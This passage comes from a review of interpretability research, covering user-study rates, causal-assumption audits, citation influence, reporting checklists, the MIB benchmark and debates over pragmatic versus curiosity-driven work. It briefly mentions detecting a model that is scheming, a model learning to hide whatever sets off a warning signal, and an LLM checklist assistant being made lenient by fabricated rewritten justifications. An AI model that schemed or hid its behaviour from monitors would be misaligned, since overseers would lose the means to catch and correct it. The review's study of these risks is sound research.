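The 128 studies with people were often weak too. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants whether they found something explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Neither design measures whether the explanation helps people make better decisions.

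Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, whose twelve properties appeared in the previous section, found a much higher rate of user evaluation. They searched twelve computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with forms of "explain" or "interpret" in the title, and read the main text of those they kept. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, about one in five evaluated it with users. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable and that the authors might have picked for that reason.

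Anecdotes are a poor test because you can't tell why an explanation looks strange just by looking at it. The method may have misdescribed the model, or it may have correctly described something strange the model learned.

The estimates differ mainly in which papers the researchers counted:

| Survey | Papers in the denominator | Who looked for a user study | Share with one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
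| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus | People, but only in the 253 papers that passed a keyword search | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 relevant papers that mention human evaluation | People | 54% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | A language model | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Papers from CVPR and ACL in 2025 | A language model | 19–20% |
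| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, from twelve conferences | People | About 20% |

A difference in venues could explain why the figure for user studies fell from 20% in 2014–2020 to 11% in 2023–2025. The older review covered twelve conferences, including CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language) as well as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to CVPR and ACL papers from 2025, they got 19–20%, about the same as the older figure.

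That check rests on few papers, however. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they analysed 79 papers from CVPR, but their percentages for that conference fit a total of 26 on every question after the first two, so the 19% would be five papers. Finding out whether practice has changed would require asking the same questions about the same conferences each year.

Neither the 11% nor the 20% covers conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. A machine-learning group may also publish a method at one conference and leave someone else to publish the user study at another. Counting papers one at a time would record the method as untested.

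A low rate of user studies isn't necessarily bad. Nauta and colleagues collect several objections to them, including that participants tend to favour simple explanations that match what they expected, which penalises methods that describe the model more accurately. Testing too early can also lead researchers to abandon a good idea. These are decent reasons to leave a user study out of a paper about faithfulness, but they don't justify leaving one out of a paper that claims its explanations are useful to doctors.

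### What people who use the methods check

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of the 43 people who responded, nine had used only models they could understand directly, so the main results exclude them. The other 34 reported checking the correctness of explanations in these ways (they could choose more than one):

| Check | Share of 34 |
| --- | --- |
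| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the field | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Didn't check, but expected explanations to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Didn't check, and weren't sure they were correct | 8.8% |

The last two rows add up to eight people, the 23.5% who, as Moshkovitz and colleagues put it, either didn't evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Agreement with experts, the most common check, has a similar weakness, as the pneumonia example showed.

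Of the 34 people, 15 (44.1%) didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number said the methods had helped significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't report how many people gave both answers. But 26 people found the methods at least moderately helpful, so at least seven of them didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

Those seven may be right that the methods helped. A developer who follows a heat map to a mislabelled image can confirm the error by looking at the image, but a clinician who feels more confident after reading an explanation has no such confirmation. The survey can't separate these cases because it relied on people's own ratings of the help they got instead of measuring it.

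Only one of the 34 respondents said the method hadn't helped at all, perhaps because satisfied users were more likely to answer. The answers are mostly about older techniques, since 24 respondents had used feature attribution and four had used mechanistic interpretability. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether anyone finds SAEs or circuits helpful.

### An audit of causal assumptions

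Lin and Liu's audit is the most direct check of mechanistic work against a proposed norm. One coder examined ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and related methods. None had a separate section on its causal assumptions, six discussed assumptions in part, and four didn't state any.

None of the ten papers followed Lin and Liu's format, which is unsurprising because the papers predate it. The six partial discussions are more informative because they suggest that authors often know about the problem but leave readers to piece the assumptions together.

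The coder also looked for what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution, which means treating a good score, such as high faithfulness, as proof of a causal claim without stating the other assumptions the claim depends on. Five papers did this and three did it partly. The other two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, kept the score and the assumptions separate. This pattern is plausible because patching experiments can easily mislead, but Lin and Liu picked the papers themselves, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

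In the larger audit of 30 abstracts, the coders again found no dedicated section on assumptions. This adds almost no evidence, because coders can't tell from an abstract whether the main text has such a section, although Lin and Liu treat it as their most robust result.

The coders also disagreed often about substitution. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers had substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Under the stricter rule, the count included all six papers on SAEs but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patches have made authors in that area more careful. The difference is one of the few hints that criticism changes how people write papers, but it is based on only 13 abstracts.

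### Reviewers who looked for actionability

The 21.8% at the 2025 workshop is the only figure on actionability that comes from reviewers. Orgad and colleagues cite it as a sign that papers often don't state what anyone could do with their findings.

The 21.8% figure is hard to interpret because one reviewer was enough to flag a paper, so the figure depends on how many reviewers each paper had. If every paper had three, and they flagged papers independently, each reviewer would need to flag only about 8% of papers to produce 21.8%. If reviewers mostly agreed, the rate per reviewer would be much closer to 21.8%. Orgad and colleagues don't report the number of reviewers or how often they agreed.

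The authors had also chosen to submit to a workshop on actionability, so they presumably made more effort than usual to describe a use. But a reviewer might have thought a paper unhelpful without saying so in the review. The figure is consistent with the view that vague applications are common, but it can't support the companion post's stronger claim that most existing work is low on both concreteness and validation.

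### Has the research influenced anyone else?

All these surveys look at what a paper contains when it is published. A paper that names no use might still change how others build models. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) looked for such influence in natural language processing (NLP).

They began with the 9,248 papers published at ACL and EMNLP, the two main NLP conferences, from 2018 to 2023. They then added every paper that cited these or was cited by them, which gave a network of 185,384 papers. The conferences had assigned 477 of the original papers to interpretability and analysis. For papers published elsewhere, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the topic from the title and abstract. It identified interpretability papers with 78% and 88% accuracy on two checks.

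Researchers compared citations by calculating the chance that a random interpretability paper had more citations than a random paper from another area in the same year. This is better than comparing averages, which a few famous papers can dominate. In 2023, an interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper, where 50% would mean no difference. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the field, although the same is true of other areas.

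Mosbach and colleagues also measured how often a paper lay on the shortest chain of citations between two others. By this measure, interpretability was the second most central area, after large language models.

They then surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Among those outsiders, 60% said interpretability work had given them research ideas and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Only nine of the 138 said it didn't affect their work at all. Most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible.

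Respondents valued interpretability research most for work on bias and reasoning, where 72% and 63% called it very important. 31% said it wasn't important for engineering large language models. People who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it rated its effect on progress lower than others did. They may know its weaknesses better, or outsiders may see only the best papers.

This survey probably also attracted people who already cared about the subject. PhD students made up 41.3% of respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research.

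### Is the influence mostly conceptual?

Orgad and colleagues cite this study as showing that interpretability's influence is "predominantly conceptual". They add that most citations don't credit interpretability with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both papers, so this reading draws on firsthand knowledge of the study, but it goes further than the published evidence.

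To look more closely at influential papers, Mosbach and colleagues annotated 556 papers from the network by reading their titles and abstracts, and another 29 that survey respondents had named as influences. They also used labels from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, which automatically sorts citations into background, methods and comparisons of results, and marks those that seem to have strongly influenced a paper.

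Some of the findings by Mosbach and colleagues support the later reading. Other researchers cited the leading interpretability papers most often as background, but cited the leading papers from other areas most often for their methods. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability findings probably didn't drive the most influential models, methods and datasets in NLP.

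But Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from outside the field that were strongly influenced by at least one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed a new method. For instance, several papers that propose techniques for giving a language model examples in its prompt cite an earlier analysis of what such examples do. Mosbach and colleagues offer these papers as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability doesn't help anyone improve models.

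Neither result is conclusive. A background citation may mean that a finding changed how the citing researchers think, or only that they needed a reference for their introduction. The labels don't record whether a finding led anyone to change training, architecture or evaluation, so Orgad and colleagues are inferring what most citations credit. The papers with new methods don't prove that the cited finding was necessary, and they come from a group selected for being strongly influenced by ten exceptional papers.

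Mosbach and colleagues define interpretability research broadly, including any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside. Their examples of influence include bias-reduction methods that cite datasets for measuring stereotypes. Such a dataset can be useful, but it tests a model's outputs and needn't explain how the model produces them. If much of the influence comes from datasets like these, it is weak evidence that probes or circuits have practical value.

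So the study supports the narrower claim that other NLP researchers cite interpretability work mostly as background and sometimes build methods on it. It can't show how far this applies to recent mechanistic work, because much of that appeared at machine-learning conferences, on forums or on company websites, which the study didn't use as starting points. A better test would randomly sample citations to such work and ask the citing authors what they would have done differently without the work they cited.

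## Do checklists and shared benchmarks improve research?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether checklists improve interpretability research, for example by comparing papers from before and after a checklist or by giving one to only some authors. Lan and colleagues support their call for guidelines with precedents from other fields, such as MIAME, a standard for reporting experiments on gene activity, and High Integrity C++, a set of rules for writing reliable software. They describe what these standards are for, but not whether they worked. The available evidence is indirect because it comes from general machine learning and biomedicine.

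The question also concerns four outcomes that people often confuse. When a paper claims to have found a circuit, its reporting is fuller if it lists the random seeds used. The method is better if the researchers run more seeds or add a control that the circuit could fail. The result replicates if another team follows the paper and finds the same circuit. The circuit's faithfulness score is comparable with another paper's if both teams used the same model, the same sentences and the same way of switching components off.

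Reporting, reproducibility and validity can each improve without the others. A paper can describe an unfair baseline in full detail. Other researchers can reproduce a saliency map that outlines a bird even if the map reveals nothing about the network.

### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

In 2019 the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist, expecting (but not requiring) code for accepted papers that tested new algorithms, and letting volunteers sign up to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4%. This rise can't be credited to the checklist, because the code policy changed at the same time. ICML, which had no checklist until 2023, reached 67% in 2019 while only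 encouraging authors to submit code.

The checklist answers weren't always reliable. Authors said they had included code with about 40% of submissions, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those. Only 34% of reviewers said the answers helped them evaluate a paper. Those reviewers also gave higher scores, but that may only mean that people who write good papers fill in forms carefully. Volunteers signed up to replicate 173 papers and produced 84 reports that went through review. Pineau and colleagues give no overall success rate because most findings were too nuanced to reduce to a score. They say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of the work.

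NLP conferences adopted a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences. On eight of ten items, "yes" answers were more common for accepted papers than in an earlier hand check of 50 papers from 2018. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because other researchers checked the 2018 papers, while the later answers were self-reported. Authors said they linked to code in about 46% of submissions. If they overstated this as much as NeurIPS authors did, the true figure would be about 33%.

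Reporting hardly changed from one conference to the next, so any improvement seems to have stalled within a year. Acceptance rates rose with the number of "yes" answers, though again this may be because careful authors write better papers. Submissions with "yes" to every item were accepted less often than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors ticked every box without checking.

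The checklist also suited some kinds of research better than others. In the track for linguistic theory and cognitive modelling, authors answered "not applicable" about a third of the time, nearly 15 percentage points more than average. A general checklist could also be a poor fit for interpretability papers that study an existing model without training one.

The largest study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), reaches the least encouraging conclusion. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used language models to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven items, including code, open datasets and a description of the hardware. The share of empirical papers with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but the rise began years before the first checklist. The researchers also compared how fast each item was improving before and after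 each conference introduced its checklist (or, at ICLR, a guideline with an optional statement). Improvement was faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than chance would predict.

This test could miss a real effect. Once most papers report an item, its reporting rate can't keep rising at the same speed, and 91% of papers already used open datasets by 2024. ICML also had only two years of data after its checklist. At NeurIPS, five of the seven items improved faster after the checklist, compared with 10 of 28 at the other four conferences combined. AAAI required a checklist too, but only one of its seven items improved faster. The NeurIPS checklist may have been more effective, but singling out NeurIPS after seeing the numbers makes it easy to find a pattern that isn't there. Coakley and colleagues add that authors may choose conferences partly based on their requirements,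 which the study couldn't control for.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They didn't measure this share directly, but applied success rates from an earlier study to each year's papers. That study had reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, and five of 15 that shared only data. The estimate therefore rises whenever more authors share code, whether or not anyone could reproduce their results.

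### An AI assistant for filling in the form

A conference could use software to check authors' checklist answers against their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this at NeurIPS 2024. Authors who volunteered could submit a draft with its checklist, and GPT-4 commented on each answer. The trial had no control group and received 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers.

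Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. But the assistant recommended improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for every submission, so its recommendations did little to separate good papers from bad ones. Among 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy. In one case, the assistant wrongly treated a paper as involving human subjects because it discussed interpretability.

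Authors submitted 40 papers a second time. In 39 of them, they had rewritten at least one justification, the short explanation that goes with each checklist answer, and more than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. These edits don't show that the research itself changed. Of the 35 survey responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned better justifications and only six mentioned more detail about experiments, datasets or computing.

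Goldberg and colleagues also found that an author could make the assistant more lenient by having an AI system rewrite the justifications, even with fabricated content. Anyone who adopts the AI-assisted checklists that Lan and colleagues suggest would need to guard against this.

### Animal studies and clinical trials

Biomedical journals have used checklists for longer. The best known is CONSORT, which lists what a report of a randomised clinical trial should contain. In a 2012 review for Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, Turner and colleagues examined studies of journals that endorse CONSORT. Pineau and colleagues cite the review as evidence that CONSORT makes reports more complete. But journals choose whether to endorse it, and the ones that do may already have been stricter. It is also often unclear what an endorsing journal does beyond recommending the checklist.

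A randomised trial avoids the first problem. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested the checklist for ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for reporting animal experiments. It randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. The journal told authors in one group that, before review, they had to complete the checklist and give the page where their manuscript covered each item. The other manuscripts went through the usual process. Authors, editors and reviewers didn't know about the trial. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Trained assessors then scored these on 38 items, without knowing which group each came from.

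No manuscript in either group complied fully. The median manuscript met 36.8% of the relevant items without the checklist and 39.5% with it. The only statistically significant improvement was in describing how the animals were kept, such as their food and lighting, which 52.1% of manuscripts did without the checklist and 74.1% did with it. The checklist also added about three days to the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office.

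The main test was very demanding, because a manuscript had to satisfy every item to pass. Compliance was higher in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 items and lower on six, so there may have been a small general benefit. But the items aren't independent, because they come from the same manuscripts, and most of the differences were only a few points. Statements about whether researchers had assigned animals to groups at random appeared in 41.5% of checklist manuscripts and 29.1% of the others, but Hair and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison and didn't test its significance.

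The Nature group's journals got a better result. From May 2013 they required anyone revising a life-science manuscript to complete a checklist. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change, along with papers on similar topics from other publishers. The main outcome was whether a paper on animals reported every relevant item from a list of four: randomisation, blinding, how the authors chose the sample size, and which animals they excluded.

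| Papers on animal experiments | Before May 2013 | After May 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nature journals | 0 of 203 | 31 of 181 (17%) |
| Other publishers | 1 of 164 | 1 of 189 |

The comparison papers make a general trend an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned journals to the policy at random, and the Nature group may have made other changes or attracted different authors. Even after the policy took effect, more than four in five papers failed the test.

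A paper could pass the blinding item by stating that nobody had been blinded. The study therefore measured whether authors described their precautions, and it doesn't show that they took more of them. Readers still benefit from learning that a precaution was skipped, because they can treat the results with more caution.

### Why asking for a form may not change a paper

The two policies differed in several ways that could explain the results. PLOS ONE asked for the checklist at submission, and nobody compared the answers with the manuscript. If authors ignored a second request, their manuscript went forward anyway, and 31 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group had no completed form. The Nature journals asked during revision, when authors have a strong reason to do what the journal wants. A direct test would give all authors the same checklist and randomise whether an editor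 checks their answers.

*The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* gives another hint that encouragement alone does little. An automated score for reporting rose by nearly two points at *Nature* over the few years around its 2013–14 push for more rigour. PNAS had published several reports calling for more rigour, but its score rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. These are trends at two journals, and their causes may be quite different.

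NeurIPS currently rejects a paper without a checklist before review, but answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, according to the instructions reprinted in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an interpretability paper. This sensibly avoids punishing honesty, but it also means that an author can comply fully without changing the paper. Even a false answer may go unnoticed. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined three papers that came with a completed ARRIVE checklist and found that the answers didn't always match the paper. Some information on animal health and welfare was missing or marked "not relevant".

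The timing of a checklist probably matters most for the quality of methods. By the time authors see a submission form, they have usually finished their experiments. They can still look up what the animals ate, but it is too late to randomise them. In the ARRIVE trial, the one item that clearly improved was a detail that authors could look up afterwards. Similarly, in machine learning, the description of hardware was the only item that improved faster at all five conferences after the checklists were introduced. Authors already know what hardware they used and can add it in one sentence. At NeurIPS, reporting of hardware grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and 11.7 after.

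For interpretability, this suggests that a submission checklist would lead more authors to name an audience, list their seeds and state their causal assumptions. It would probably do much less to encourage well-tuned baselines or tests with clinicians. Organisers could send authors the checklist when projects begin, and ask reviewers to check one or two laborious items properly instead of collecting answers to all of them. A checklist that improves only the easy items also carries some risk, because passing it can give a study what Lan and colleagues call a "false sense of rigor".

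### Scoring methods on common tasks

A shared benchmark depends less on authors' descriptions because the organisers make many of the choices. Mueller and colleagues write that earlier benchmarks compared methods within one class, or on specific tasks and models. Their benchmark, MIB, sets the same conditions for everyone, including the altered inputs used in interventions. Outside teams used it in the BlackboxNLP 2025 competition.

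This clearly made results easier to compare for the methods that people entered. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), explored ways of combining methods for finding circuits. If each team had used its own sentences and definition of faithfulness, a reader couldn't tell whether a combination scored well because it was better or because its test was easier. The finding that SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons also depends on scoring both the same way.

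It is much less clear whether the competition changed the rest of the field. Teams that enter a competition already want their methods compared, so their behaviour is weak evidence about everyone else's. No one appears to have done a before-and-after study, which could take random samples of circuit papers from 2024 and 2026 and count how many pairs of papers report directly comparable scores.

Researchers may also tune their methods to the benchmark. Pineau and colleagues cite studies from other parts of machine learning, including image generation and language modelling, in which new methods often proved no better than older ones after a more thorough search of the settings. In some cases, changing the random starting point removed the new method's advantage. The results looked comparable because everyone reported the same metric, but the ranking partly reflected how thoroughly researchers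 had tuned each method.

Chance adds to the problem by inflating the top score. Suppose ten teams enter equally good methods, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the ten scores will on average be about three points too high. More entries increase this error, as do repeated attempts by the same team. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the MIB leaderboard stays open for new submissions. That encourages participation and reproducibility, but it also gives people more chances to fit their methods to the quirks of four tasks.

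Nobody seems to have measured how much tuning has affected MIB. The organisers could test this by rescoring the leading entries on a new task and a new model that no team had seen. If every score fell by a similar amount, the benchmark would still be ranking methods properly. If the order changed a lot, a high rank would be weak evidence that a method works elsewhere. Knowing how many settings each entrant had tried would also help, and a checklist is a good way to collect that information because the leaderboard score doesn't include it.

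### A trial that a workshop could run

An interpretability workshop could test a checklist by randomly assigning half of its submissions to use it. The organisers would make the assignments after authors register their abstracts, about two months before the deadline, so that authors have time to run a missing baseline. Papers with overlapping authors should go in the same group, because someone who sees the checklist for one paper may apply it to another.

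The checklist could have three short items: state what result would refute the main claim, compare the method with a simple alternative that received the same data and similar tuning, and provide what another team needs to repeat the main result. A volunteer would check the answers against the draft and return any they disagreed with. The control group would get the workshop's ordinary instructions, and a volunteer would check the formatting of their drafts so that both groups received some attention.

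Someone would then remove the checklists, and raters who don't know which group each paper belongs to would score every submitted paper. Scoring only accepted papers, as Hair and colleagues did, could mislead if the checklist affects which papers are accepted. For the item on baselines, the raters would also need to decide from the original abstracts which papers claim a practical use. Otherwise, authors in the checklist group could improve their group's score by deleting the claim.

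The number of papers needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the checklist. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If a fair baseline appears in 30% of control papers and 50% of checklist papers, n is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 91. The starting rates in this table are guesses, which a small pilot could replace:

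| Outcome | What counts as success | Assumed change | Papers per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | The paper states what would refute its main claim | 30% to 50% | 91 |
| Methods | A simple alternative had the same data and similar tuning | 30% to 50% | 91 |
| Replication | Another team gets the main result, within a margin set in advance | 60% to 80% | 79 |
| Comparability | Raters can identify the model, data, intervention and score well enough to compare the result with a published one | 40% to 60% | 95 |

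The organisers should choose one main outcome in advance, probably the baseline, because researchers can't meet that requirement by adding a sentence without doing the work. If only two thirds of submissions claim a practical use, the organisers would need about 137 papers per group, or 274 in total. A single workshop may not receive that many, so several would have to pool their submissions.

Detecting a smaller effect would take far more papers, about 350 eligible papers per group for a rise from 30% to 40%. User studies would make a poor main outcome because they are rare. If the true rate were the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues reported, detecting a doubling would take about 3,300 papers per group. Even at a rate of 11%, it would take 175.

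Unreliable ratings would also increase the number of papers needed. In the ARRIVE trial, two assessors agreed on at least 80% of the questions for 72% of manuscripts, but on one question about statistics their agreement was slightly worse than chance. Suppose the raters wrongly classify 15% of the papers with a fair baseline and 15% of those without one. A true increase from 30% to 50% in the share of papers with a fair baseline would then look like an increase from 36% to 50%, and the trial would need about 193 eligible papers per group instead of 91. Hair and colleagues trained their assessors on papers with agreed answers and had a third person settle disagreements, which seems worth copying.

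Replication would take the most work. Going by the table, it would need 158 attempts, nearly twice the 84 reports reviewed in the NeurIPS 2019 challenge. The organisers could replicate a random 40 papers from each group, but this would reliably detect only a very large improvement, from 60% to about 87%. They could still publish the replication reports, which would be useful to readers of those papers even if the comparison between the groups were inconclusive.

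## Should all interpretability research have to be useful?

The trial proposed in the previous section would treat a fair baseline as a sign of good research. That makes sense for papers that claim a practical use, but some researchers object to judging interpretability by its uses. They argue that knowledge is worth having for its own sake, that nobody can foresee its uses, or that the most valuable use is still far off.

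### Galileo's telescope

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes the first argument with a story about Venetian glass. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, told the story at a NeurIPS workshop when someone asked what he thought of Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach.

Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made lenses for spectacles, which let people with poor sight go on working for many more years. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo built his own a year later, raised its magnification from three times to twenty, and showed Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

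Bau thinks AI has created a similar moment. Humans used to be the only clear example of rational thought, and now researchers have a second one that they can take apart. They can scientifically study what thinking, belief and meaning are, and Bau wants them to do so "even if there is no practical reason".

Orgad and colleagues cite Bau for a weaker argument, that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights, and say they don't disagree. This doesn't answer the stronger claim that some questions are worth asking for their own sake, even when everyone knows the answers will never be useful.

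A reader of Bau's post objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long wrestled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help settle them. Bau agreed and added some context to it. On this account, Galileo could have met some of the demands in the checklists, because he had a precise question and knew which observations would bear on it, but he couldn't have named an action or an audience outside science. He also depended on a practical trade for his lenses, so Galileo's story suits a field that does both kinds of work.

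Bau thinks his lab's most important goal, ahead of pure science, is to help people understand more of the world as AI advances. His example is Schut and colleagues' work teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters. Orgad and colleagues list the same work as a success for actionable interpretability.

### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that asking for a theory of change steers people away from important science, because it is nearly impossible to identify one in advance for the biggest breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, least of all before they had their theories. Potts gives other examples of subjects that people once considered irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption and neural networks until recently.

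These are all successes, and exploratory projects that found nothing tend to be forgotten, which makes the record hard to interpret. Suppose one exploratory project in 200 produces something worth 1,000 units and the rest produce nothing, while every focused project is worth 1. Exploration is then worth 5 on average and is the better choice. If only one exploratory project in 2,000 succeeds, the average is 0.5 and exploration is the worse choice. A sample of 50 exploratory projects would contain no successes 78% of the time in the first case and 98% of the time in the second. Both a run of failures and a few famous successes are therefore weak evidence about whether exploration is worthwhile.

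Google DeepMind's team concedes that basic science may work like this, and says its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. The team mainly argues that more of the researchers who share its goals should take a pragmatic approach than do now. It expects curiosity-driven work to be overrepresented because researchers enjoy it, but admits that this is hard to judge. It describes its two-week limit as a time to check in, after which a group can continue or try another approach to the same problem.

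The two sides therefore disagree mostly about proportions, and neither has good data on the current mix or the best one.

### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team argues, in a personal capacity, for trying to understand neural networks completely. One purpose of this research is to find out whether a model is scheming when its behaviour doesn't reveal the answer. The essay compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

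The essay's other main argument is that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better idea of when it will stop working.

The OpenAI researcher also thinks progress is measurable. One test replaces a model's real internal activity with activity simulated from written explanations of its features. If the explanations are right and complete, the model should perform as well as before. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The researcher cites smaller circuits as a sign of progress. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, while newer circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. But the newer circuits come from models that the team trained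 to be easier to interpret, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

Better scores on these tests wouldn't count as actionable under Orgad and colleagues' definition, because the objective is still within interpretability. The OpenAI tests are a more demanding measure than the SAE error that Google DeepMind spent months reducing, but it is just as unclear what a partly understood model would be good for.

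One critic of the essay questioned what "full understanding" could mean, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If well-supported approximate answers are enough, the critic saw little difference between seeking full understanding and pragmatic interpretability. The critic still wanted the work to continue, partly because it might apply to very different future systems.

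A defender replied that there is a limit to what pragmatic methods can achieve, because optimising a model against a warning signal encourages it to hide whatever sets off the signal. A developer who understood the cause might be able to fix it directly.

### What survives a comparison with baselines

Another objection is that a pragmatic field will keep only work that improves a metric. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, describes two scoreboards, one for learning how a model works and one for improving an outcome such as monitoring. Studying internals takes extra work, but researchers who do it then compete with prompting and other methods that don't require that work. Projects survive if they beat the baseline, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

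The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It uses a language model to describe a model's internal activity in words. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a given description, and that the description may include things that aren't there. The post concludes that the method may fail on both scoreboards. That seems too harsh, because an unreliable description can still suggest something to test.

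Google DeepMind's team asks for baselines mainly from papers that offer a method, which gives some protection against the trap. But the team thinks that most contributions to safety are in practice about methods, because findings about current models rarely apply directly to future ones. On that view, most papers would still need baselines. The team also cut back its SAE research while still regarding SAEs as a powerful way to discover things that nobody was looking for. Ordinary baselines test that ability poorly, because a researcher can't train a probe for a concept before thinking of it. The hidden-goal exercises described earlier test it better, so researchers can avoid the trap by choosing tasks that reward discovery.

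In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that mechanistic interpretability deserved so much effort. They argue that years of work had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the field was on the right track toward something like an accurate MRI scan of a model.

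"Failed" is too strong, given results such as the direction that controls refusal. But the complaint about effort could still be right, because the same people might have achieved more with other methods. Even Potts, who defends the field, says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, to prepare for when those tests begin to fail.

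### From a lookup store to model editing

Orgad and colleagues mention two lines of exploratory work that later led to something useful. Citation counts like those of Mosbach and colleagues can't show whether a finding changed what anyone built, so it helps to read the later papers.

The first line begins with *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), the paper by Geva and colleagues that described some transformer layers as a lookup store. (Mor Geva is also an author of the actionability paper.) It writes the layer's calculation as

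output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The layer compares the input x with each row of K, called a key, and adds up the corresponding rows of V, called values, each weighted by how well its key matches x. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already described the layer this way in 2017. Geva and colleagues investigated what the keys and values of a trained model contain.

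Meng and colleagues cite this account in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), but say that their own hypothesis differs from it. Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as a separate memory, while Meng and colleagues treated a whole matrix of weights, W, as one memory that returns the value Wk for a key k. They based their editing rule on a 2020 paper by Bau and others. In the simplest case, where the new key k* has length 1 and the existing keys are spread evenly in all directions, the rule is

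W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ

The edited matrix returns the new value v* for k*, and its answer for any key at right angles to k* stays the same.

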